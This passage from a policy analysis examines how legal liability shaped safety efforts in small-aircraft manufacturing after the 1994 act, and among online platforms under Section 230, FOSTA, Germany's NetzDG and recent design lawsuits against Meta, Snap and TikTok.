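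Only accident investigators routinely record whether pilots wear seat belts and file flight plans, and careful pilots have fewer accidents, so the investigators' files contain too few of them. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked separately at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on weather, such as a sudden, unforecast change of wind, because careful and careless pilots should be about equally likely to have these. In these accidents, planes no longer covered by makers' liability were 14.5% more likely to have been inspected in the past year, compared with 5.5% in accidents of all kinds. Their crews were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans, and a combined score for all the recorded precautions rose by about a tenth.

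These changes fit the models in which victims share control of the risk and take more care when they bear more of the loss. But part of the improvement may have come from mechanics, who may inspect planes more carefully when they have more to lose. Once injured people could no longer sue the maker, their lawyers turned to maintenance shops and plane rental businesses, and Rodriguez reports that insurance rates for some of these businesses tripled. Helland and Tabarrok thought that victims could rarely recover damages from anyone else after the Act, so the two accounts disagree about how much liability shifted from makers to others.

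Helland and Tabarrok also warned against applying their result to other products. Aviation is heavily regulated, its users can easily find safety information, and a pilot controls far more of the risk than most consumers do.

### What the makers did

The study isolates changes in users' care because the planes already existed. For the same reason, it has no direct evidence on whether the Act led makers to spend less on designing safe planes. Makers had designed these planes at least 18 years earlier, when they still expected to be liable for as long as each plane flew.

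The Act also left most of the liability on a new plane in place. Suppose a plane will fly for 40 years and its maker expects to pay the same damages each year. If the maker discounts future costs at 7% a year, the damages after year 18 make up only about a quarter of the total in today's money. A precaution that saved the maker $1,000 in expected damages before the Act would still save it about $755. The models would predict a small cut in safety spending at most, and nobody has measured whether that happened.

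Production recovered. Shipments tripled to 2,816 in 2000, Piper came out of bankruptcy in 1995, and Cessna opened a new factory for single-engine planes in 1996. The experts GAO consulted rated the Act as the most important cause, ahead of the growing economy and of schemes that let several companies share a business aircraft. But the average new piston-engine plane cost 25% more in 1999 than in 1994, after inflation, even though makers had said that liability added $70,000 to $100,000 to the cost of each plane.

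Tarry and Truitt (1995), in *Rhetoric and Reality*, explain why that figure was misleading. If a maker pays $20m a year to insure 100,000 planes already in service and builds 200 new ones, dividing the bill among the new planes gives $100,000 each. The maker would owe most of that bill even if it built nothing, as Cessna found after 1986. The bill could still stop a company from borrowing or finding a buyer, and a French firm dropped its plan to acquire Piper in 1991 for this reason. But it is not a cost of building one more plane, so removing it gives a company little reason to cut prices.

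Some new models had better safety equipment. Cessna's planes after 1994 had fuel-injected engines, more shock-resistant seats and better warning systems. Cirrus, a newer company, sold a plane with a parachute that could lower the whole aircraft. It is hard to credit the Act with these changes, because Cirrus had few old planes to be sued over, and in 1994 NASA, the US space agency, had started a joint research programme to bring new technology into small aircraft.

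The clearest case of liability holding back a product comes from Unison Industries, Sontag's company. Before 1985 it developed an electronic ignition to replace magnetos, a much older technology, but did not sell it because lawyers might have used it to attack the magnetos already in service. Castaing described the same fear in the car industry. After the Act, Unison spent $3m on development and brought an electronic system to market, which it said it would not have done otherwise. The new ignition mainly improved performance and reduced maintenance, rather than improving safety.

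Engineers also complained that lawsuits took money away from better designs. Peterman (1994), in *General Aviation Engineering in a Product Liability Environment*, reports that between 1982 and 1992 one company's outside legal costs and payouts on an engine line averaged 51% of its engineering spending on that line. Makers also removed useful advice from manuals, such as how a pilot without instrument training could get out of a cloud, because a lawyer might say it encouraged people to fly into one. Peterman nonetheless accepted that liability had made engineers pay more attention to how parts fail and how well a cabin protects people in a crash.

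The best evidence that lawsuits could force a maker to fix a design comes from the V-tailed Beech Bonanza. Tarry and Truitt report that about 250 of these planes broke up in the air, killing more than 500 people. Government investigators recommended a redesign in the 1950s, and a 1958 company study put the extra cost of a conventional tail at about $1,047 a plane. For the 10,000 or so that Beech sold, the change would have cost roughly $21,000 for each death. Beech blamed pilots who flew too fast, and won every case until 1985, when an Alabama jury found the tail defective. Beech strengthened the tails only after that verdict and another prominent crash. This account relies heavily on an article in a magazine for trial lawyers, but Bonanzas with conventional tails broke up less than a twentieth as often.

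The plane in the Alabama case was 23 years old when it crashed, so the 1994 Act would normally have barred the suit. Rodriguez thinks the exception for makers that hide information would probably have allowed it. Makers still face 18 years of liability, and Flying's *Manufacturer Mandates* describes them responding with strict requirements for training, maintenance and operation.

Flying as a whole continued to get safer. Accidents per 100,000 hours fell from 10.67 in 1983 to 6.56 in 2002, and Rodriguez calculates that they fell faster after the Act than over the whole period. The surge in crashes that some trial lawyers had predicted did not happen, but the overall accident rate is a poor guide to the safety of new designs. Shipments in 2000 equaled just over 1% of the fleet, and investigators blamed only about 1% of accidents on design or manufacturing defects, so the total would barely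 have changed even if makers had doubled the number of defects.

### Why sales collapsed

If liability did cause the collapse in sales, it may have made flying more dangerous by keeping old planes in the air. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, argue that liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986 and cut sales of new planes by 90%. They estimate that the ageing of the fleet made the accident rate 25% to 35% higher between 1981 and 2000 than it would otherwise have been. Higher prices also led buyers to build planes at home, and these crash more often. By 1993 companies were selling more than 2,000 aircraft a year as kits, over twice the number of finished planes, partly because the buyer of a kit became the plane's legal manufacturer.

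Liability is to blame for this harm only to the extent that it caused the slump, and Tarry and Truitt think it was not the main cause. In the late 1970s, dealers bought planes expecting inflation to raise their value, and flying schools ordered more because veterans were rushing to train before their government subsidy ended. This left makers with a large surplus when fuel prices jumped in 1979, interest rates reached 19% in 1981 and the economy shrank in 1982. Sales had also halved between 1966 and 1970, before liability was a major expense.

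Other critics blamed the decline on a federal luxury tax and the large supply of used planes. The tax is a poor explanation, because it began in 1991 and production had already fallen by 94% between 1978 and 1988. Used planes are a better explanation, since a Cessna from the boom years was a close substitute for a new one and cost much less. But liability may have caused some of the demand for used planes by raising the price of new ones.

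Business jets are a useful comparison because Cessna and Beech kept making them profitably under the same liability law. Professional pilots fly most jets and have few accidents, and makers can more easily cover legal bills in the price of a machine that costs millions. But weekend flyers were also more exposed than jet buyers to high interest rates and fuel prices, so liability and economic conditions could each help explain the contrast.

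The recovery after the Act suggests that liability was only one cause of the industry's decline. According to Aviation Consumer, Cessna's chairman had said before the Act that unlimited exposure to lawsuits was the sole reason the company closed its single-engine production lines, and Cessna promised to build more than 2,000 new piston planes a year. In 2000 the entire industry shipped 2,816 aircraft, including jets. By then it had recovered about a ninth of the yearly sales it had lost since 1978.

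## Platforms under immunity: the record since 1996

The 1994 Act protected aircraft makers only from claims over old planes. Two years later, Congress gave online platforms much broader immunity under Section 230, which covers a platform from its first day, however little it does to keep people safe. US law has therefore rarely made platforms pay for harm their users cause. The largest platforms still spent billions of dollars on moderation (finding and removing harmful posts). Supporters and critics of the law disagree about whether they did so because of the immunity or despite it.

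### Two readings of Section 230

Supporters note that the law removed the penalty *Stratton Oakmont* had created for screening posts. Inserra (2026), in *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230*, a Cato Institute paper, calls the choice services had faced the "moderator's dilemma". Section 230 also lets platforms end lawsuits cheaply. Inserra cites estimates from Engine, a group that supports start-ups, that a platform usually pays $15,000 to $40,000 to get a case dismissed at the outset, while a case that continues can cost hundreds of thousands. A forum facing five suits a year might pay $150,000 with immunity and more than $1m without it, even if it won every case.

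Critics point out that the law removed an incentive to spend on safety. Verveer (2023) argues in *Content Moderation in the United States and Europe* that an immune platform spends on moderation based on what it thinks its users and advertisers want. The economic models predict the same, along with little spending to prevent harm to outsiders.

These arguments are compatible because each side compares Section 230 with a different rule. Supporters compare it with the *Stratton Oakmont* rule, which penalized platforms for moderating, while critics compare it with something closer to negligence, which would penalize them for moderating too little. Evidence that platforms moderate a great deal therefore helps the supporters' case but does not answer the critics.

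*Disrupting the Narrative*, by Bagchi, Banker and Ogunleye, reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, acted on about 50 million pieces of hate speech in the second half of 2021, and that YouTube removed more than 200,000 hateful videos. It adds that users have repeatedly sued platforms for removing posts, and that Section 230 lets platforms end such suits early. Removal counts do not show how much a platform missed. In a sample of 10,000 tweets from August 2020, Twitter had acted within a month on 3.6% of those that most reviewers considered hateful, and on 9.1% of those that every reviewer did.

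### What moderation budgets responded to

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, has published several figures for its safety work.

| Date | Staff working on safety and security | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10,000 | Not given |
| 2019 | Not given | $3.7bn planned for moderation, or 5% of revenue |
| September 2021 | 40,000 | More than $13bn since 2016 |
| October 2024 | 40,000 | More than $50bn since 2016 |

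The last row comes from a Meta executive's testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca, 2024). It implies that Meta spent $13bn in five years and then $37bn in the next three with the same number of people. The company probably changed what it counted, and no US rule defines safety spending, so the totals are a poor guide to how much spending grew.

The rise in staff after 2016 is easier to interpret. *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts* (Wagner, 2021) dates the spending from that year's US election, after which Facebook was criticized for years over Russian interference on its service. The company announced the 2021 totals days after a newspaper reported that it had failed to fix harms its own researchers had identified (Reuters, *Facebook spent over $13 billion on safety, security since 2016*, 2021). That gave Facebook a reason to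 choose flattering numbers, but it had already hired the staff.

Advertisers also influenced platforms. In March 2017 AT&T, Verizon and other large companies stopped advertising on YouTube after advertisements ran beside extremist videos. That December YouTube's chief executive promised that Google, its owner, would have more than 10,000 people working on problem content in 2018. Facebook was harder to influence. More than 1,000 advertisers boycotted it in July 2020, yet its third-quarter revenue rose 22% from a year earlier because millions of smaller businesses kept buying advertisements.

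Bigger platforms spent more on safety, but not in proportion to their size. Facebook's planned safety spending for 2019 exceeded Twitter's entire annual revenue, according to *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2021). Before its sale in 2022, Twitter had about 4,000 safety staff. Facebook had ten times as many, but its revenue was more than 20 times Twitter's. The two companies may have counted different jobs as safety work.

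In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta had estimated that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. According to the documents, in early 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue. Meta called the 10% estimate rough and too broad. The models predict that an immune firm will set a limit of this kind, since the people who lose money to a scam bear most of the cost.

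### Cuts since 2022

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022. Australia's online safety regulator reported that by the end of May 2023 the company had cut its safety staff by about 30% and its safety engineers by 80%. In July 2023, Musk said advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Lost advertising is the main cost of neglecting moderation for a platform that is immune from liability, and the prospect of it did not prevent these cuts.

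In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users. It also stopped searching automatically for less serious violations and concentrated on illegal or severe material such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. Section 230 protected the company equally before and after, so it cannot explain the change. Donald Trump, who had long accused platforms of censoring conservatives, was about to return as president.

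Meta then began to replace reviewers with AI. Meta (2026) said in March that it would rely less on outside contractors and would introduce new systems once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. In early tests, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. By June, AI was handling half of content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), the Financial Times reported that the share could pass 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year and that the change could save billions of dollars a year.

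Meta employees told the Guardian that layoffs had left "skeleton teams" and that AI removed legitimate posts because it missed nuance, especially in languages other than English. Summaries of the article disagree on the size of the cuts. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that some teams lost half or two-thirds of their staff, while Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that they kept half or two-thirds. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account removals on Meta's services in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, though it may also have become better at finding them. Meta replied that its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

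If Meta's figures are right, safety improved while spending on reviewers fell, so a smaller moderation budget does not prove that a platform is taking less care. But outsiders cannot check the figures, and a wrongly removed user is unlikely to win damages because Section 230 protects platforms when they remove too much as well as when they remove too little.

### How much users reward moderation

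If users and advertisers set the level of moderation, it matters how strongly they respond to it. *The Economics of Content Moderation* (Jiménez-Durán, 2021) describes two experiments on Twitter that tested this. In the first, Jiménez-Durán collected 6,000 tweets, nearly all containing slurs about disability, and reported a random half to Twitter. Reporting raised the chance that a tweet disappeared within three weeks by 1.4 percentage points, from about 2% to about 3.5%. Users whose tweets were reported did not post less, or less hatefully. But the people they had replied to spent about 10% more time on Twitter, or ten minutes a week. The increase was about 13% for replies that human reviewers classed as attacks.

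This gives a platform that sells advertising a reason to moderate even if nobody can sue it. However, the estimate looks too large. Twitter visibly punished few of the reported authors, and told Jiménez-Durán that about 7% of the others had broken its rules. If these punishments caused the whole effect, the punished authors' targets would have had to more than double their time on Twitter. Twitter may have locked many more accounts than it disclosed, or chance may have inflated the result.

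The second experiment surveyed 3,000 American Twitter users. Jiménez-Durán told one group that Twitter acted on 3.6% of hateful tweets and the other that it acted on 9.1%, figures based on the two definitions of hate from the sample of 10,000. Both groups then stated how much money they would need to give up social media for a week. The averages were $33.7 and $33.6, so making moderation appear two and a half times as strict had almost no effect on how much users valued the service.

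Jiménez-Durán concludes that Twitter's moderation was neither far too lax nor far too strict for its users. The result also means that users gave Twitter little reason to moderate more. The question covered seven social media services, so a change in how people felt about Twitter alone may have been hard to detect. Both groups were told that less than 1% of tweets were hateful, so the experiment tested whether users value punishment, not whether they would pay to see less hate. Jiménez-Durán accepts in ProMarket that violence and other harm outside the service could justify more moderation than users want.

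The median respondent to the survey also thought that a third of tweets were hateful and that Twitter acted on 36% of them. Polinsky and Shavell's argument that markets can replace liability depends on buyers roughly knowing the risk, but these users overestimated how common hate was by a factor of at least 30.

Liu and colleagues model how moderation could pay for itself. Users range from mild to extreme, and everyone dislikes reading posts more extreme than their own. If users care far more about reading than posting, a platform that removes nothing might attract only the most extreme 28% of the public. If it instead removed everything more extreme than the views of the mildest 45%, it would attract that 45%. If users care mostly about posting, moderation drives away more people than it attracts, so the platform leaves everything up.

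In this model, a platform funded by advertising earns a fixed sum per user, so it may gain nothing from better technology for detecting extreme posts. A subscription platform does gain, because people will pay more for a cleaner service. Meta is funded by advertising and still invested heavily in better detection, but the model includes only revenue, not the billions Meta could save on reviewers.

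### What the courts protected

In *26 Words*, Zaher (2021) drew a random sample of 181 from 340 federal rulings between 2010 and 2020 that mentioned Section 230, and excluded 41 in which it was a side issue or the defendant was a public body. Courts granted immunity under Section 230 in 111 of the remaining 140, or 79%. An earlier study by the law professor David Ardia found a rate of 59.8% in 184 rulings from 1996 to 2009, but it included state courts, which may explain part of the increase.

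In 130 of the 140 rulings, courts based their decision on the provision that a platform is not the publisher of what others post. Only five were based solely on the provision that protects good-faith removal, which most directly encourages moderation. This supports the critics less than it seems to, because courts also apply the publisher provision to suits over removals. That provision is easier for platforms to use because plaintiffs cannot demand evidence of good faith.

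Zaher's study is an undergraduate thesis, and it discloses that Zaher had worked for nine months at a large technology company. The counts are simple enough that neither fact matters much. A bigger problem is that rulings exist only where somebody sued. Strong immunity discourages people with hopeless cases from suing, so the 79% figure may understate how often immunity would protect a platform. The rulings also don't show what the platforms spent on safety.

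### Investment across countries

The most cited statistical evidence for Section 230 compares investment in American and European internet companies. *Don't Shoot the Message Board* (Masnick 2019) credits Section 230 with two to three times as much investment in US platforms as in European ones, which had a conditional safe harbour similar to the US rule for copyright. The Copia Institute, Masnick's think tank, published the report with NetChoice, a trade association whose members include large platforms.

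Masnick reached that range by halving a gap of four to six times between 2005 and 2007, because American venture capital was already about twice as large as European. The report also states that US companies were five times as likely as European ones to raise over $10m, and nearly ten times as likely to raise over $100m. Those ratios compare numbers of companies and do not adjust for the US sample being more than twice as large.

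| | United States | Europe | Ratio of totals | Ratio per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies in the sample | 27,538 | 12,381 | 2.2 | |
| Raised over $10m | 2,680 | 466 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Raised over $100m | 410 | 47 | 8.7 | 3.9 |

A gap remains after this correction, but liability is only one possible cause. Europe also had a younger venture capital industry and many separate national markets. Masnick tried to address this by looking at music streaming, where copyright rules on the two continents were similar. European companies raised $900m and American ones just over $300m, which Masnick takes as a sign that US platforms lose their advantage without Section 230. Most of the European money went to Spotify and Deezer. According to its launch post on Techdirt, the website Masnick edits, the report is not meant to be definitive.

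*The Unintended Consequences of Internet Regulation* (2023), a follow-up study by the Copia Institute and CCIA Research Center, found that stricter rules often came with drops in investment of 15% to 73%. CCIA is another trade association for technology companies.

Even a perfect version of this comparison would not measure safety. Investors put more money into an industry that can leave some of its costs with victims. Both supporters and critics of Section 230 would therefore expect more investment in immune platforms.

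### No comparison group

Helland and Tabarrok could measure the effect of the 1994 aircraft law because it treated planes older than 18 years differently from newer ones. Section 230 covered every US platform from the same date, and hardly any industry existed before then to compare with. Google dates from 1998, Facebook from 2004 and YouTube from 2005. Comparing the US with other countries helps little because the largest platforms run much the same service everywhere. It is also unclear what would have happened without the law, since *Stratton Oakmont* was a single trial court's decision and other judges might have preferred the newsstand rule that protected CompuServe.

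The closest thing to a comparison is how one company treats different harms. Section 230 does not cover copyright claims, and platforms are protected from them only if they meet the conditions of the 1998 safe harbour. In March 2007 the television and film company Viacom sued YouTube for more than $1bn over clips of its programmes. That October YouTube launched the system now called Content ID. Copyright owners supply reference copies, software compares every upload with them, and the owner can block a matching video or take a share of its advertising revenue. Google said in 2018 that it had spent more than $100m on the system.

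YouTube built Content ID while the law was unsettled and Viacom's billion-dollar claim against it was pending. It did not need the system to keep its safe harbour. In 2010 a trial judge held that it was enough to remove clips promptly after notice, as YouTube had done when it took down about 100,000 within one business day of a notice from Viacom. An appeals court revived part of the case in 2012, the judge ruled for YouTube again in 2013, and the companies settled in 2014.

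Besides the lawsuit, YouTube had commercial reasons to build Content ID. It had promised Warner Music an identification system in September 2006 as part of a licensing deal, and Content ID makes money because most copyright owners choose to take advertising revenue from copies instead of blocking them. Copied videos are also much easier to detect than libel, which has no reference copy to match against. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share digital fingerprints of terrorist material, although Section 230 protected them from most lawsuits over such material. That suggests ease of matching mattered as well as liability.

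Privacy offers a second comparison, because Section 230 does not protect a company from regulators over its own handling of users' data. After a developer misused Facebook users' data, the company paid a $5bn penalty to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, under a settlement that took effect in April 2020 (Meta, 2026). Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* reports that the company has spent more than $8bn on privacy since 2019 and has over 3,000 people working mainly on it. Its chief privacy officer for products says the company realised in the summer of 2019, when the regulator announced the penalty, that it needed to invest far more. But Facebook quadrupled its safety staff between 2016 and 2021 without a comparable penalty for what its users posted, so scandal may have been enough to raise both the safety and privacy budgets.

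## Platforms where immunity was cut back: statutes, foreign law and design lawsuits

Cuts to platforms' immunity are better tests of how liability affects safety spending than Section 230 itself, because they start on a known date and affect one kind of harm. In 2018 Congress removed part of the immunity for sex trafficking, and Germany began threatening large platforms with fines for leaving unlawful posts up. Since 2021 some US courts have also allowed lawsuits over a platform's design rather than its users' posts.

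### FOSTA and the sites that closed

Congress was reacting to Backpage, a classified-advertising site with $135m in annual revenue and a large business in sex advertisements. Some of the people advertised were victims of trafficking, which in US law means commercial sex that involves force, fraud, coercion or anyone under 18. Senate investigators reported in 2017 that Backpage had deleted words such as "teenage" and "little girl" from advertisements before publishing them. But three young women who said traffickers had advertised them there had sued Backpage and lost because of Section 230, according to Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform*.

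The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, or FOSTA, let victims sue platforms that knowingly assist, support or facilitate trafficking, and let states prosecute them. It also made it a federal crime to run a platform with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

| Date in 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 March | The Senate passes FOSTA |
| 23 March | Craigslist closes its US personal advertisements |
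| 6 April | The Justice Department seizes Backpage |
| 11 April | President Trump signs FOSTA |

Craigslist blamed the new law for its decision. Backpage closed because prosecutors seized it under existing money-laundering and prostitution laws. The two largest sites for sex advertisements disappeared within two weeks of each other, so any study that compares crime before and after April 2018 measures the effects of both closures, only one of which FOSTA caused.

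Zeng, Smith and Danaher, in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, studied 153 cities. Every city lost both sites at about the same time, so the researchers compared cities where people had advertised heavily on the sites with cities where people had advertised little. By the seventh month, about 73 extra advertisements had appeared elsewhere for every 100 lost from the two sites. More than three-quarters of the increase went to sites outside US jurisdiction, and some American sites moved their registration abroad. Reported trafficking, prostitution arrests, rapes and killings of women did not change significantly. Zeng and colleagues stress that they measured the effect of the shutdowns, not of FOSTA as a whole.

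They call these results precise, but only some of them are. The margins of error include a rise or fall of about a fifth in killings of women and a quarter in reported trafficking. Economists had earlier found that killings of women fell by 10% to 17% in cities where Craigslist opened its erotic services section. Closing such sites could have reversed a fall of that size without the study detecting it.

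Surveys of sex workers suggest that the closures did harm. In one from 2018, 60% of respondents said they took on less safe clients because of FOSTA, and the share who could screen clients fell from 92% to 63%. In another, from 2020, a third reported more violence. Advocacy groups for sex workers ran both surveys, and people hurt by the closures had more reason to answer. Respondents also could not separate the effect of the law from the loss of Backpage.

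The best evidence that FOSTA reduced trafficking is indirect. A preliminary draft by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, uses prices from a website where customers review sex workers. After the law passed, prices for the youngest group rose 7% to 17% relative to those for older groups, which would fit a smaller supply of minors. But the site did not allow reviewers to list anyone as under 18, so most of the youngest group may have been young adults. That group also accounted for only about 400 of the 4,730 observations in the main analysis.

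GAO reported in June 2021 that the Justice Department had charged the new crime in only two cases. One defendant was acquitted on that count, and the owner of a site called CityXGuide pleaded guilty. One person had sued for damages under this part of the law, and a judge dismissed the case. Prosecutors already had racketeering and money-laundering laws that worked, and GAO found that evidence had become harder to collect as sites moved abroad.

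GAO did not review the lawsuits that FOSTA allowed under an older trafficking law. In 2022 a federal appeals court limited these lawsuits in a case against Reddit, ruling that victims must show the platform's own conduct broke the criminal law. A platform that had only failed to look for trafficking kept its immunity.

Platforms mostly responded by withdrawing services. Craigslist said it could not take the risk without jeopardising its other services. Cloudflare, which helps websites stay online, dropped a social network that sex workers had set up as a refuge, and its general counsel linked the decision to the company's attempts to understand FOSTA. Reddit closed several forums. The law encouraged this by leaving it unclear whether a site was liable only if it knew about a particular advertisement, or whether knowing that such advertisements existed was enough.

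There is much less evidence that platforms invested in detection. In the two months after FOSTA passed, at least two of the remaining advertising sites added rules against trafficking to their terms or web pages, which costs almost nothing. Replacements for Backpage appeared in Poland with a notice that no operator reviewed or screened the content. Because FOSTA punished knowing conduct, a site could reduce its legal risk by knowing less about its content, much as it could before Section 230.

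### Germany's fines for leaving posts up

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) relied on a regulator instead of lawsuits by victims. Parliament passed it in June 2017, and from January 2018 its main duties applied to social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany. A network had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other unlawful posts within seven days. A post was unlawful if it broke one of about 20 existing criminal laws, such as those against threats and incitement to hatred. The regulator could fine a company up to €50m for failing to handle complaints properly, but not for a single wrong decision.

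Facebook opened a second review centre in Germany in autumn 2017, and by early 2018 about 1,200 people in the country were reviewing posts for it. They made up roughly a sixth of its reviewers worldwide, though Germany had less than 2% of its users. Facebook was expanding its safety staff everywhere at the time, but the concentration in Germany is hard to explain without the law.

The economists Raphaela Andres and Olga Slivko compared tweets about migration and religion by followers of far-right parties in Germany and in Austria, which shares Germany's language but had no such law until 2021. After the German law took effect, software rated the German tweets as less hateful relative to the Austrian ones, by roughly 6% to 11% of the average score. Austria's far-right party joined the government in December 2017, two weeks before the German duties began, and that may have changed its followers'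 tone.

Jiménez-Durán, who ran the Twitter experiments, also studied crime with Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz. They compared German towns with many far-right Facebook users to towns with few. After the law, hate crimes against refugees fell by about a further 1% for each standard deviation of extra far-right Facebook use, which is a typical gap between a town and the average. The effect is small, though this method misses any fall that was the same in every town. Attacks on refugees had also been falling since 2016, as fewer refugees arrived. If they fell fastest where the far right was strongest, the estimated effect of the law would include some of that decline.

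Critics expected platforms to delete lawful posts, because the law punished a company for leaving an unlawful post up but not for removing a lawful one. In the first days of 2018 Twitter blocked the account of *Titanic*, a satirical magazine, for parodying a far-right politician. The platforms' own reports show that they rejected most complaints in the first half of that year.

| Platform | Posts reported under the law | Posts removed | Share removed |
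|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 362 | 21% |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 28,645 | 11% |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 58,297 | 27% |

These figures show that platforms did not delete everything that was reported, but they do not show how many of the removed posts were lawful. Facebook's total was so low partly because its complaint form was hard to find, and in 2019 the regulator fined it €2m for under-reporting complaints. Platforms also checked posts against their own rules first, and those rules prohibit much that German law allows.

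The Future of Free Speech, a research group that campaigns for free expression, tried to measure over-removal in 2024. It collected comments from large German Facebook pages and YouTube channels and had lawyers assess the ones that later disappeared. About 99% were lawful. But the page's owner or the commenter might have deleted them, and spam is lawful too, so the figure does not show how many comments platforms removed for fear of a fine.

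Germany later gave users more protection against wrongful removal. In 2021 its highest civil court ruled that Facebook must tell users when it removes their posts and let them respond before it suspends an account. Parliament also required platforms to review disputed decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act replaced most of NetzDG in 2024.

### Lawsuits over a platform's design

In the United States, plaintiffs got around Section 230 by arguing that an app was a defective product. In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car, which had reached 123 miles an hour, left the road and hit a tree. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed over a photo or video. Many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour. Two of the families sued Snap, Snapchat's maker, for negligent design.

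A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but a federal appeals court revived it in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). The court reasoned that Snap, like any manufacturer, had a duty to design a reasonably safe product, and that the families' claim did not depend on anything a user had posted. *Larsen* had placed a similar duty on car makers in 1968. Snap removed the filter about six weeks after the ruling and said few people used it. It had kept the filter for five years after a family in Georgia first sued over a crash, adding only a warning and some limits.

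*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) went further because it concerned a video. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after copying a "blackout challenge" that TikTok's software had recommended to her. Another federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect the recommendation because it was TikTok's own speech, and sent the case back to the trial court. In 2025 a different appeals court disagreed, ruling that Facebook was immune for the posts its software recommended. Whether a platform can be held liable for its recommendations now depends on where the plaintiff sues, as liability for crash protection did after *Larsen*.

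Omegle, a site that paired strangers for video chats, closed in November 2023 as part of the settlement of a design lawsuit. The site had matched the plaintiff, then an 11-year-old girl, with a man who went on to abuse her for years. In 2022 a federal judge held that Section 230 did not bar her claim, because Omegle could have stopped pairing children with adults without reviewing anything they said.

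Thousands of families, schools and states then sued the largest platforms over features, such as endless scrolling, that they said kept children hooked. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who had used their services since childhood, a day after a verdict against Meta in New Mexico (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026)). The Los Angeles jury awarded $6m, about 20 minutes of Meta's 2024 revenue. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

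Few of the later cases reached a verdict. A Florida teenager dropped his case against Meta in July, days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). In October Meta settled with two more plaintiffs, leaving Snap as the only defendant in their case (CBS News, *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*).

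The largest settlement came in a lawsuit by states, which accused Meta of misleading the public about safety and collecting young children's data. The trial began on 18 August 2026, and eight days later Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1bn over ten years while denying the allegations. The maximum is about $1.7bn a year, or 1% of Meta's 2024 revenue. A federal judge approved the deal with 29 states the day it was reached, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

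The required product changes may matter more than the money. As listed in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), they include:

- a limit of two hours a day for users under 18, and a block from midnight to 6am, which only a parent can lift;
- no counts of likes and no cosmetic-surgery filters for users under 18;
- a response within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content;
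- an independent auditor who can take concerns to the states' attorneys general.

Platforms had already introduced weaker versions of some of these measures.

| Product change | What came before it |
|---|---|
| June 2021: Snap removes the speed filter | An appeals court had revived *Lemmon* the month before |
| December 2021: Instagram offers "Take a Break" reminders | A whistleblower had released internal research, and Instagram's head was about to testify in the Senate |
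| March 2023: TikTok sets a 60-minute daily limit for users under 18, which most can extend with a passcode | Politicians were calling for a ban on TikTok, and families had begun to sue |
| September 2024: Instagram makes teenagers' accounts private by default and mutes notifications at night | States had sued Meta 11 months earlier, and Congress was debating a child-safety bill |
| August 2026: Meta accepts default time limits and an auditor | Two juries had found against Meta in March, and the states' trial had begun |

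Only Snap's change came soon after a court had removed a platform's immunity and without a larger political campaign that could also explain it. The measures of 2021 to 2024 followed pressure from Congress and the press as well as lawsuits, and they were mild. At the trial, the states argued that Instagram's head had publicly praised "Take a Break" although very few teenagers used it (LAist, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026). Meta presents the 2026 changes as a continuation of its earlier work, but it had not previously let an outside auditor report to the states.

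Even in 2026, pressure came from proposed legislation as well as lawsuits. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, credited both the evidence emerging at trial and a bill pending in California, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

The settlement also went beyond what the families could have won in court. In 2023 the same federal judge ruled that Section 230 barred their claims that platforms should have set default time limits or blocked use at night. Other claims survived, including those about weak parental controls and age checks. A company that faces a long trial over some features may therefore agree to change others that the law still protects.

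Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that lawyers have relabelled decisions about users' posts as product defects, which strips Section 230 of its effect without Congress repealing it. It also says that experts reject the claim that social media is addictive in the way the lawsuits assume. If those experts are right, the lawsuits are pushing platforms to spend money on the wrong precautions. A speed filter is easier to separate from users' posts than an endless feed, because people scroll a feed to see the posts. Families suing over chatbots have adopted the same design theory.

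### When platforms exit, over-remove or improve

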